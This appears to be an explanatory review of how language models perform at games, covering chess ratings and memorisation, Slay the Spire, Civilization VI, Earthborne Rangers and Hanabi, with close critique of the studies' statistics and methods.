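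*LLM CHESS* also measures the quality of individual moves, counting a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31 percent of its moves, and o4-mini at medium effort on only 4 percent. This measure misses many mistakes in one-sided games. By its formula, losing a knight in an equal position lowers a player's chance of winning from 50 to 25 percent, but losing one when already a queen ahead lowers it only from 96 to 90 percent. A good player is usually far ahead of a random opponent, so its blunder rate will look low even if it often gives pieces away.

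The strongest models played Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable skill, to get an Elo rating. o3 at low effort had the highest rating, 758. The average Chess.com player has a rating of 611, and a random player would have −122. o3 scored 72 percent against the engine's 750 setting and 3 percent against its 1,375 setting. The 72 percent alone would suggest a rating above 900, so o3 must have scored worse than expected against weaker settings. Time-outs, which counted as losses in these games, may be the reason.

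*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* and *LLM CHESS* give o3 similar leads over a random player, 934 and 880 points respectively. The first rates o3 at 1,334, almost 600 points higher than the second does, mainly because its scale places random play higher, at 400.

### Known and unknown positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared three sets of 500 positions to find out how much models depend on remembering standard openings. The known positions had each appeared at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. The researchers created the nearby positions by playing ten random moves for each side from the normal setup, and the unfamiliar ones by placing the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on the board at random.

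Pleiss and colleagues measured centipawn loss, which is how much a move worsens the player's position in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 per move and counted an illegal move as 1,000. Some of the GPT-5 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

| Average loss per move (illegal moves in brackets) | Known | Nearby | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
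| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |

Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar. Illegal moves account for much of the decline, but not all. On legal moves alone, Gemini's average loss still rose from about 12 in known positions to 136 in nearby ones and 439 in unfamiliar ones. In the unfamiliar positions, the legal moves of the GPT models with little or no reasoning were no better than random.

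Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence of a failure to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. But a king placed at random is probably in check much more often than a king in a standard opening, and a player in check usually has few legal moves, so a legal move is harder to find. Claude's count of illegal moves also includes answers that did not contain a move in valid notation. These made up 14.4 percent of all its answers and almost half of those counted as illegal. Pleiss and colleagues propose a fairer test with rare positions that have as many pieces and legal moves as familiar ones.

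They also conclude that reasoning in current models mainly amplifies memorisation. One reason they give is that moderate reasoning raised the ratio of GPT-5's loss in unfamiliar positions to its loss in known ones from about 16 to 25. But the ratio grew because the loss in known positions fell almost to zero. The difference between the two losses shrank from about 795 centipawns to 287. Reasoning also reduced the loss more in nearby positions (by 85%) than in known ones (by 77%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it mostly helps models remember.

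The finding that progress is slowing has a similar weakness. The average loss fell by only 14 percent from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but this comparison used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. With moderate reasoning, the loss fell by about 76 percent.

The other two models were also run at settings far from their best. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gives Gemini 3 Flash a rating of 328 with minimal reasoning and 1,866 with medium reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning is rated 7, well below random play. The experiment is therefore clear evidence that models rely on familiar positions when they answer almost immediately, but weaker evidence about models that reason at length. Even so, GPT-5 still lost the equivalent of about three pawns per move in the scattered positions after writing about 17,000 tokens.

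### Chess in late 2026

Current reasoning models play much better than the models in any of these studies. The table gives ratings from the hobbyist leaderboard in November 2026, at each model's best setting.

| Player | Lichess rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2,243 | 2,038–2,449 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,996 | 1,895–2,096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,867 | 1,637–2,098 | 11 |
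| Maia-1100 | 1,628 | fixed | 537 |
| o3 | 1,334 | 1,079–1,589 | 27 |

GPT-6 Astra has the most reliable rating of the new models, and it should score about 89 percent against Maia-1100, the amateur-level program that no model in *ChessArena* could beat. Astra's rating is equivalent to about 1,763 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, according to the leaderboard's estimate. That is the level of a solid club player, several hundred points below a master.

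Chess strength does not closely follow a model's age or general ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model without a reasoning mode, is rated 1,643, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol, a July 2026 model rated 1,587. The older model was probably trained on many written records of chess games and continues them well.

On the leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, all at high reasoning effort, each made a legal move on the first attempt 99.7 percent of the time, but their ratings are 2,178, 1,148 and 1,072. This suggests that Gemini's lead of more than 1,000 points comes mostly from choosing better among legal moves.

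## Long games with chance and changing conditions

Unlike chess, many games involve luck, and some take far more decisions. *Slay the Spire* is a single-player computer card game. The player starts with a small, weak deck and adds cards while fighting through three acts of monsters. Each act ends with a boss, and death ends the run. Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026), in *AlphaDefect*, count about 800 decisions in a run of the sequel, *Slay the Spire 2*, with one of its characters. About 85 percent are moves in combat. The rest, such as which card to add or which route to take, affect every later fight. The number of decisions that reach a language model depends on the harness. For example, a typical run in *AgenticSTS* (2026) has only 67 strategic calls to the model.

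### What hundreds of decisions add

The benefit of an early choice often comes late in a run. At a rest site, the player can either recover health or upgrade a card. Suppose resting gives a 95 percent chance of reaching the final boss and then a 50 percent chance of beating it, while upgrading gives 90 and 60 percent. Resting wins 47.5 percent of runs and upgrading wins 54 percent, but a player who thinks only about the next few fights will rest. According to Chen and colleagues, adding more cards, by contrast, tends to help a player survive early and hurt the run later, because the final bosses have so much health that a deck's damage has to keep growing during the fight.

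Luck makes it very hard to work out which earlier choices caused a result, a problem called credit assignment. If a choice raises the chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent, a player needs about 9,800 runs with each option to detect the difference reliably. Programs trained on the game get that much practice. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on 1.3 to 6.7 billion decisions per character, which corresponds to millions of runs. A language model on its first run has to judge the choice from general knowledge.

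Chen and colleagues also measured how much luck matters near the end. They took 241 positions from just before the last two bosses, all from runs their program later lost, and replayed them with new random events. The program won both fights 41 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent among all runs that reached the same point. The losing positions were therefore worse than average, but many of the losses were due to bad luck.

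Players also have to change their plans. One character can build a deck around poison or around small knives called shivs. A player who collects some poison cards and then stops finding them must decide whether to wait for more or switch to shivs. In games with rivals, a good plan can become useless because someone else is about to win.

A model that loses such a game may have failed in at least four ways, which predict different things:

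| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| It lost information in a long text | it plays better when the harness puts the missing facts back in the prompt |
| It did not monitor its rivals | it plays better when the harness reports their progress every turn |
| Its credit assignment is weak | it plays better when a stronger player makes the early choices |
| It learns nothing lasting | its later games go no better than its first |

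### *Slay the Spire* from easiest to hardest

Epoch AI released SpireClimb in October 2026 to test language models on both *Slay the Spire* games, which the models play by clicking on the screen. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models could barely beat the original game a few months earlier. The best now win more than 90 percent of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20 percent at the hardest.

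Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that at the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 percent of its runs and GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent, while the other models won almost none. Sol's three-point lead over Astra could easily be due to chance, even if each had played 100 runs.

Programs built for these games do much better. *Amber Eye*, by the developer 8e9f, describes a program that won 90 of 100 runs at the original's highest difficulty, all with the same character. AlphaDefect, which Chen and colleagues built for the sequel, won 62 to 77 percent of runs, depending on the character, without searching ahead.

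| Game and setting | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised program | Top human players (estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, easiest | 98% | – | – |
| Original, hardest | 17% | 90% | 85% |
| Sequel, hardest | 35% | 62–77% | 95% |

Neither program had advance information about the random events, so bad luck can't explain most of Astra's losses. The interface can't explain them either, because Astra clicks on the same screen at the easiest setting and wins almost every run.

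The difficulty levels of *Slay the Spire* are easier to compare than tic-tac-toe and chess, which differ in almost everything, because the harder levels add handicaps to largely the same game, with similar cards and a similar number of decisions. The fall from 98 to 17 percent is therefore little evidence of how a longer horizon affects play. Harder settings leave less room for error. At the easiest, a player can waste health or carry a mediocre deck and still win, so Astra may be making much the same mistakes at both settings but losing because of them only at the harder one.

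The original game is almost ten years old, and the models know a lot about it from training. Ou and Chen added the sequel, released in 2026, to check how much that knowledge matters. Astra's higher score on the sequel suggests that its skill is more than memorised advice. The score doesn't show that Astra plays the sequel better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Chen and colleagues report that human players who uploaded their runs won only 11 to 20 percent of them at that difficulty, depending on the character. Astra seems to be better than a typical player who uploads runs and far worse than an expert, although the game's version changed between the two sets of results.

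Some of the models' mistakes look like weak credit assignment. A Japanese news article, *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究* (Fujiwara, 2026), describes a study in which GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.1 and other models played Slay the Spire at the highest difficulty. They struggled in the second half and lost because they played too safely. A model that overvalues immediate safety would play this way, for example by resting when it should upgrade a card.

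Late deaths alone are weaker evidence, because the last fights are also the hardest. Depending on the character, 47 to 68 percent of AlphaDefect's losses come at the last two bosses. Chen and colleagues suspected that one character's decks were to blame and tried five ways of improving them, but none raised the character's win rate. Language models' late losses could also come from either their earlier choices or how badly they fight the bosses. Giving them a stronger player's deck just before the final act would show which.

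### A rival overlooked in *Civilization*

In the strategy game *Civilization VI*, players build cities, do research, trade and fight for up to several hundred turns. They can win in six ways, including science, culture, diplomacy and conquest, so they have to watch which one each rival is pursuing.

Liam Wilkinson gave a language-model agent 76 tools for playing the game and described one match in a June 2026 blog post, *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*. The agent had the dominant trade network, allies on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. Meanwhile, French culture spread through the map's cities for about a hundred turns, and the agent recognised the threat too late to stop it peacefully. On turn 305 the agent destroyed the French city of Toulouse with nuclear weapons. France still won, but by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

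Wilkinson attributes the oversight to the way the agent receives information. A person sees the map, the notifications and the movement of units without asking for them. The agent gets a four-line overview of its own treasury, research and cities, and has to call other tools to learn about nearby enemies or rivals' progress. He calls this the "sensorium effect".

One game can show that an agent can lead on most measures and still miss a threat that its tools would have revealed, but not how often this happens. The oversight may not have caused the agent's loss, since France won another way.

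*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence from 23 games played by agents using four families of models. The agents were advised to check every player's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. They won three games and lost 20, and in 8 of the losses the agent did not check at all during the last 20 turns.

Eight of 20 defeats is 40 percent, but with so few games the true rate could be from about 22 to 61 percent. In the other 12 defeats, the agent checked during those turns but still lost. It may have looked too late to respond, or it may have been too weak to stop the winner. Andrews and colleagues did not test whether checking more often would win more games. A harness that printed every rival's progress each turn would test this directly.

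The agents also carried out only some of their own plans. They kept a diary of what they intended to do over the next five to ten turns, and the experimenters checked whether they did it within ten turns:

score = (plans carried out + ½ × plans partly carried out) ÷ all plans.

An agent that carried out five of ten plans and part of two others would score 60 percent. The actual scores ranged from 48 to 66 percent. Agents may have had good reason to drop some plans, such as an enemy attack, but the measure counts a sensible change of plan as a failure. It is therefore poor evidence of how well agents adapt to new conditions.

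### Practising the same game

Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models play a hard game better after losing it, as people usually do. It uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a wilderness exploration board game obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised good strategies. In the first experiments, models played the first five in-game days 10 or 30 times and could take notes between attempts. Only the last fifth of their games counted, which gave them good reason to use the earlier ones for practice.

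Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found no improvement in Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 over 30 attempts. All three completed far fewer objectives than an expert, who completed 20 out of 21. Their main tactical weakness was handling "fatigue", a kind of damage that removes cards from the player's deck, because a day in the game ends when the deck runs out.

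| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

These figures fit the formula rounds = 24 ÷ (1 + fatigue), which is how long a 24-card deck would last if each round used up one card through normal play plus those lost to fatigue. Reducing fatigue from 2.1 to 1 would give a model about four more rounds each day to pursue objectives. But the models often rushed towards an objective without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that caused the fatigue.

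The models also experimented too little. Players can build 32 basic types of deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Yet each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games. The newer Opus 4.8 tried far fewer decks than the older Opus 4.1. If a model never tries an alternative, its results can't show that the alternative is better, however good its notes are.

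With a strategy guide written by an experienced player, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so bad notes were only part of the problem. The models also struggled to use good notes. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Newer models have overtaken these results. GPT-6 Astra learned to exploit a card that let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, which summarises his work on the benchmark, Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts this way. The best human player used the same card, which Epoch AI then banned to test a wider range of skills. The ban makes the test more informative about ordinary play, but finding the trick was also a success at exploring the game.

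A model can score well without learning from practice, because it may play well from the start. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* instead measures the effect of practice by taking a model's better score from the last two games of a ten-game run and subtracting its better score from a separate two-game run. Both numbers are the better of two attempts, so the longer run gets no extra chances at a lucky score. In July 2026, the differences were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other frontier models had gained two or three.

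Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Opus 5.5 may be missing from that list because the experimental settings differed. Epoch AI's human baseline comes from 13 people, whose learning score compares their final two games with their first two. The first two games didn't count, which may have made the human gains look larger, although the records show that people tried hard from the beginning.

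The best language models can now learn from repeated play, though in July it was reasonable to claim that language models could not. Their notes are still a weak point. An outside audit of the July version found that agents left contradictions uncorrected and filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes. In this test, agents can keep specific lessons only in their notes, whereas models that write programs to play *StarCraft* can store what they learn in code.

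### Length and lost information

Length alone no longer stops the best models from finishing a game. *hurtling through 2026* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after about 112,000 steps and that Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. Even a tiny error rate would make this nearly impossible if every step had to be right. But a player who loses a battle in *Pokémon* can try again, whereas losing a fight in *Slay the Spire* ends the run.

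Forgetting also probably doesn't explain most losses in *Slay the Spire*. The player can look up the deck, health, relics (items with permanent effects) and map at any time, so little depends on remembering earlier turns. The harness in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) takes advantage of this by giving GPT-6 Astra, in each request, the current state, its notes on its last four actions and a strategic note of at most 1,200 characters, which the model updates itself. In *Civilization*, too, the agent could have found out about French culture by asking, even if it had forgotten an earlier report.

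Memory matters more when a model has to carry lessons from one game to the next. In EBR-bench, the harness shortens the record with a summary once it reaches a set length, a process known as compaction. If lost details were the main problem, models should do better when compaction happens later. Epoch AI compared a limit of 250,000 tokens with one of about 90 percent of the model's maximum:

| Model | Effect of the lower limit on the score |
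|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points |

The points are percentages of the 21 objectives, so GPT-5.5 gained almost three objectives from earlier compaction and Fable 5 lost two and a half. Only Fable 5 clearly benefited from keeping more text. GPT-5.5 may have lost some details in the summaries, but keeping a long record seems to have hurt its play more than losing those details did.

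A different harness can also greatly change scores in short, unfamiliar games. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of such games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and almost 100 percent with a custom adapter, according to R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Better memory is one possible reason, but a new harness can change several things at once. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes another setup in which Astra could run its own code, which would help with calculation as well as memory.

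## Coordinating with hidden cards in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game in which two to five players try to play cards in the right order. Each player can see every hand except their own, so they depend on hints from their partners. They often have to work out why a partner gave a hint before they can use it.

### The rules

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5. Its score is the sum of the top cards, so the maximum is 25, although some shuffles make that impossible. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

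- give a hint, which means pointing out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand, and costs one of the team's eight tokens;
- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which stays on the table if it comes next in its stack, but otherwise costs the team the card and one of its three lives.

Playing a 5 also recovers a token. The game ends when the team completes every stack or loses its third life. If the deck runs out, each player takes one more turn and then the game ends. Some tests give a team that loses its third life a score of zero, while others count the cards it had already played.

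### One hint with two meanings

Suppose the red stack is at 2 and there is one red 4 in the discard pile. Your partner, who holds no red cards, points to a card in your hand and tells you it is your only red card. Seven red cards are hidden from you: two 1s, one 2, two 3s, one 4 and one 5. Only a 3 is playable, so if you go by the words alone, the chance that you can play the card is 2 in 7, or 29 percent.

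But your partner can see the card, and hints are scarce. Your partner would hardly spend one on a red 1 or 2, which are now useless. It is more likely that the card is a 3 and you should play it, or that it is the last 4 or the only 5 and you should keep it. Which of these is likelier depends on what you were about to do. Many players discard their oldest card when they have no better move, so a hint about that card may be a warning. Bayes' rule combines these considerations:

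P(card | hint) ∝ P(card) × P(partner gives this hint | card).

The table uses invented but plausible figures for how often a partner would give the hint.

| Your red card | Unseen copies | Chance of the hint if you would keep the card anyway | Chance of the hint if you were about to discard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (playable) | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 or 5 (irreplaceable) | 2 | 10% | 80% |
| 1 or 2 (useless) | 3 | 2% | 2% |
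| **Chance that it is a 3, given the hint** | | **86%** | **49%** |

The same hint about the same card makes it probably safe to play in one case, but gives it only about an even chance in the other. If you play it and it is the 5, the team loses a life and can never finish the red stack.

Working out what your partner meant by a hint is first-order theory of mind. Your partner also needs second-order theory of mind, because a hint is useful only if they correctly predict how you will read it.

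### What a turn requires

On every turn, a player has to:

- update what each of its own cards could be, including the cards that a hint left out (if one card is your only red one, the others are not red);
- keep track of what each partner knows, which is different from what the player can see in that partner's hand;
- choose between a play that might fail, a hint that uses up a token, and a discard that might throw away a card the team needs.

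Hints become scarcer as the number of players grows. Players draw a new card after each play or discard, so a two-player team that starts with 40 cards in the deck after the deal can make at most 42 plays and discards. A perfect score takes 25 plays, which leaves room for 17 discards, each of which returns a hint token. Adding the eight starting tokens and one for each of the first four 5s played gives at most 29 hints. The same calculation gives 22 hints for five players.

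| Players | Cards per hand | Partners' cards in view | Most hints in a perfect game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 29 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 25 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 22 |

With more players, each player has to track what more people know, but also sees more of the deck and holds fewer unknown cards. A lower score with five players therefore doesn't by itself show that a model struggles to coordinate with more partners.

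### SPIN-Bench's scores

In SPIN-Bench, o1's average Hanabi score fell from 16.4 with two players to 14.8 with three or four, and 14.2 with five. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that even strong models have more trouble coordinating beliefs as the number of agents grows.

The other models don't support this very well. Of the nine models tested, four scored lower with five players than with two, and the other five scored higher. The average score over all nine was 7.0 with two players and 7.6 with five. Many of these models played so badly that they may have lost most of their games early, in which case the number of partners would hardly matter.

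Yao and colleagues don't report how many games were played, but the number was probably very small. All 32 scores for the eight models other than DeepSeek-R1 are multiples of 0.2, which suggests five games per setting. If a team's score typically varies by about 3 points from game to game, the difference between two five-game averages has a standard error of 1.9 points, so o1's decline of 2.2 points could easily be luck.

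Yao and colleagues also compared the models with 54,977 human games recorded on the board game website BoardGameGeek. Most human scores were between 15 and 25. The researchers found that every model scored below the first quartile, the score that three quarters of the human games reached or exceeded.

### Three ways to present the same game

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models much more carefully. Every team consisted of copies of one model. For each number of players from two to five, the models played the same ten shuffles of the deck, so no model did better just because it got easier cards. They played under conditions named after characters from Sherlock Holmes:

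- **Watson** gives the bare state: the stacks, tokens, lives and discards, the partners' cards, and what each player has learned directly from hints.
- **Sherlock** adds deductions, in the form of a list of the colours and numbers that each card could still be, given the hints so far. It also adds strategy advice and tells the model to calculate probabilities before it chooses.
- **Mycroft**, which only the stronger reasoning models played, takes away the lists and the record of what partners know. The model has to write its own deductions on each turn, and it gets them back on its next turn.

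When given deductions, the best reasoning models averaged about 15 to 18 points. Grok-3-mini did best in games with three players (18.0) and four (17.4), partly because it rarely lost lives. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives and then played cautiously, sometimes too late. Scores generally fell as the number of players grew.

The extra material in Sherlock helped some models and hurt others. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average by 2.9 points and o4-mini's by only 0.6, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which played without extended reasoning, lost 4.1 points, and Grok-3 lost 3.9. According to Ramesh and colleagues, models without a reasoning mode could follow a simple rule such as "always play the safe move", but often became confused when they had to calculate probabilities. Some errors were more basic, such as when one model played a green 5 on a green stack at 2 and expected to gain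 three points.

Every model in the main comparison did worse when it had to keep its own notes. Compared with their Sherlock scores, o3 dropped 1.2 points, Grok-3-mini 2.1, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 each.

Losing the lists of possible cards probably explains little of o4-mini's lower score in Mycroft. It averaged 15.0 with supplied deductions, about 14.4 with the bare state in Watson, and 11.3 with its own notes in Mycroft. The most likely cause of the larger drop is that o4-mini had to keep track of each player's hints itself in Mycroft, whereas Watson gave it an accurate, up-to-date record.

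This record is hard to keep because the cards move. Suppose a player's fourth card is red and the player then plays the second. The cards to its right shift one place left, so the red card is now third, and a new card goes at the end. A note that still describes the fourth card as red refers to the wrong card, and later deductions from it will be wrong too. This is like tracking swaps in a list, except that the player has to do it separately for each person's knowledge.

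Ramesh and colleagues used o4-mini to compare the notes from five games with the true game state. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.46 overall and o4-mini's scored 0.25. Grok-3-mini also lost fewer points from having to rely on its notes. This fits the bookkeeping explanation, but the comparison covers only two models, and o4-mini judged its own notes.

### DeepSeek-R1's 6 and 14

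The two studies disagree most about DeepSeek-R1. SPIN-Bench reports a score of 6.0 points with two players, while Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with their bare prompt. They take the difference as a sign that unstable testing has made language models look worse at cooperation than they are.

A bad prompt is the obvious suspect, but it may not be the cause. Ramesh and colleagues also had Grok-3-mini play one five-player shuffle ten times with each of several prompts:

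| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Bare state (Watson) | 12.2 |
| SPIN-Bench's prompt | 14.5 |
| SPIN-Bench's prompt without its deductions | 15.4 |
| Deductions, advice and probabilities (Sherlock) | 16.1 |

In this test, the model played better with SPIN-Bench's prompt than with the bare one, so the prompt doesn't always make play worse. It could still make DeepSeek-R1 play worse, especially with two players, since the test covered only one model and one shuffle.

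The same test shows how much one game can change an average. One of the ten Watson games ended early with a score of 3, and without it the average would have been 13.2 instead of 12.2. DeepSeek-R1's averages in SPIN-Bench (6.0, 16.0, 11.3 and 13.0) are consistent with three games per setting. If so, two early defeats could produce a very low average. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 14 average exactly 6. The choice of shuffles also matters, because a few unlucky deals can make up most of such a small sample.

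DeepSeek-R1 may also be unusually likely to lose two-player games early. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), it played 100 games with programs that imitate human players. It averaged 5.43 with two players and 14.38 with three, close to its 6.0 and 16.0 in SPIN-Bench. The median two-player score was 0, so the team lost all its lives in at least half of the two-player games.

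But that average can't be compared directly with the 14.2, because Dizdarević and colleagues give a lost game zero points, while Ramesh and colleagues count the cards the team had played. If 60 of the 100 games were lost after the team had scored an average of 10 points, counting those points would raise the average from 5.43 to 11.43 without any change in play. An average score in Hanabi therefore combines how well a team plays with how often it loses the game, and a good report should give both.

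### Playing with copies and with strangers

Most of these results come from self-play, in which all the players on a team are identical copies. Specialised programs are almost perfect at this, with the best scoring about 24 points in two-player games and one that searches ahead averaging 24.61. But self-play can reward private codes that only the copies understand. Training this way raises a program's expected score with copies of itself, but nothing in the training raises its score with a different partner.

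For example, two copies of a program could learn that a hint about red means "play your newest card", whatever its colour. This convention works between the copies, but a partner who takes the hint literally will play the wrong card. A program from another run of the same training might learn to use blue instead, and the two programs would then fail together even though each plays well with its own copy.

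Dizdarević and colleagues measured how badly this can go with human-like partners. These partners learned from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live, then practised with a penalty for departing from the human style.

| Player, with a human-like partner | Average score, two players |
|---|---|
| Another human-like program | 22.76 |
| Off-belief learning (no human data) | 21.04 |
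| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 |
| Ordinary self-play training | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 |

Off-belief learning discourages private codes by training the program to interpret hints without assuming that its partner uses one. Its high score shows that a program can cooperate well with strangers without having seen a human game.

Players on hanab.live follow the "H-group conventions", a shared set of strategies for giving and reading hints. Describing these conventions to DeepSeek-R1 nearly doubled its two-player score, so some of its trouble came from not knowing its partner's conventions. It still lost at least half of those games. In three-player games, where it had done much better without the description, its score rose only from 14.38 to 14.62.

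Ramesh and colleagues tested cross-play by putting one Grok-3-mini in a team with one to four copies of o4-mini, using the Mycroft condition. Teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3 points, and teams of Grok-3-mini alone averaged 14.9. Adding one Grok-3-mini to an o4-mini team raised the team's score by about 1.7 points.

The mixed teams scored between the two, while programs trained in self-play often score very poorly with an unfamiliar partner. This is probably because language models learn how to play from similar human texts and mostly give hints that make sense when taken literally. But weak players also have fewer points to lose when partners play differently. Two programs that rely on elaborate codes can drop from 24 points to almost nothing if their codes differ, a risk that models without a code don't face. A test with only one pair of models can't show how language models cooperate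 in general.

### Comparison with people

The best reasoning models in Ramesh and colleagues' newer study compare slightly better with people than the SPIN-Bench models did. The researchers collected 80,699 human games from BoardGameGeek. When supplied with deductions, the best model for each number of players reached about the first quartile of human scores, still below the median human team.

Strong human players score much higher. In the hanab.live games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, they averaged 23.4 points with two players and 23.3 with three. No game scored below 13, so either these players hardly ever lose all their lives or the released data omits such games. Ramesh and colleagues also cite a generalist Hanabi program that averages at least 20 points with two to four players and about 18 with five.

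No one seems to have published Hanabi scores for models released in 2026. The newest models in these tests are from 2025, and language models have since improved greatly at chess and at simple tracking tasks. Better tracking should reduce the losses in Mycroft. Whether it would help with an unfamiliar partner is less clear, because a model can remember every hint and still misunderstand why the partner gave it.

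### Stating a belief and acting on it

In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure theory of mind separately from the game score. They had 14 models play 30 to 50 five-player games each. Whenever a player gave a hint, it wrote down its reason for the hint and how it expected its partner to interpret it, and the partner wrote down its actual interpretation. A language model then judged how well the partner's interpretation matched the reason, to measure first-order theory of mind, and how well it matched the prediction, to measure second-order theory of mind.

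Models that scored higher on theory of mind also played better. Game score had a correlation of 0.76 with first-order theory of mind and 0.58 with second-order. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner accurately matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret you.

Fourteen models are too few to show which correlation is stronger. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.92 for the first correlation and from 0.07 to 0.85 for the second, so the second could easily be the stronger one.

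The correlation also doesn't show that better theory of mind causes better play. A more capable model will probably do better at both. Good play could also raise the theory-of-mind score, because a sensible hint is easier to interpret than a pointless one. Since the players were all copies of one model, their statements may have matched only because copies tend to write similar things.

Some pairs of models had almost the same theory-of-mind scores but very different results. Liang and colleagues report game scores as percentages of the 25-point maximum, and the table converts them back to points.

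| Model | First-order (of 100) | Second-order (of 100) | Game score (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.5 | 53.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.6 | 54.5 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.7 | 69.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.7 | 65.3 | 6.4 |

Qwen3-30B stated its partners' intentions no better than Llama 3.1 70B, yet scored almost five times as many points. A player can correctly write "my partner wants me to play this card" and then play a different one, or understand that a hint was a warning not to discard a card and still discard it two turns later. Liang and colleagues measured what players wrote when someone gave a hint, but the score also depends on every other decision, including those made on turns when nobody gives a hint.

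All the scores in this test are very low. The best average was DeepSeek-R1's 7.5 points out of 25, although it scored 13.0 with five players in SPIN-Bench. No model's games lasted more than 26 turns on average, too few for a five-player team to use up the 30 cards in the deck. Most games must have ended early, either because the team ran out of lives or because the harness stopped them. The test therefore provides little evidence about cooperation late in a game.

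An experiment could test whether misread hints lower the team's score by showing the partner the real reason for each hint. This would break the rules of Hanabi, but it would remove misinterpretation. A sharp rise in the score would mean that misreading hints had been a major problem, while little change would mean that the problem was in acting on them.

### Training a small model on rated moves

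Ramesh and colleagues also trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B. One of its games from before training shows a failure of theory of mind. On the first turn of this two-player game, the model's partner held a yellow 1 and a white 1, both playable. The model could see these cards and wrote that its partner must know about them too ("they already know that from their own hand"). It therefore treated every useful hint as redundant and gave a hint about the 3s, which nobody could play yet.

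After learning to imitate games by o3 and Grok-3-mini, the model pointed out the 1s instead, and its partner chose to play one on the next turn. The model had learned the right move, but its explanation was still wrong about what its partner would see. It described the hint as singling out the yellow 1, when the hint identified both 1s. Imitation raised the model's average score in the Sherlock condition by only about 21 percent, from 4.8 points.

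Training on rated moves worked much better. In earlier games, o3 had rated each possible move from −1 to 1, and these ratings were used as the reward instead of the result of the game. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 answers for each position, and the training made an answer more likely if its move was rated higher than the average of the others.

| Condition | Before | After training on rated moves | o4-mini |
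|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied deductions (Sherlock) | 4.8 | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Own notes (Mycroft) | 1.7 | 8.3 | 11.3 |

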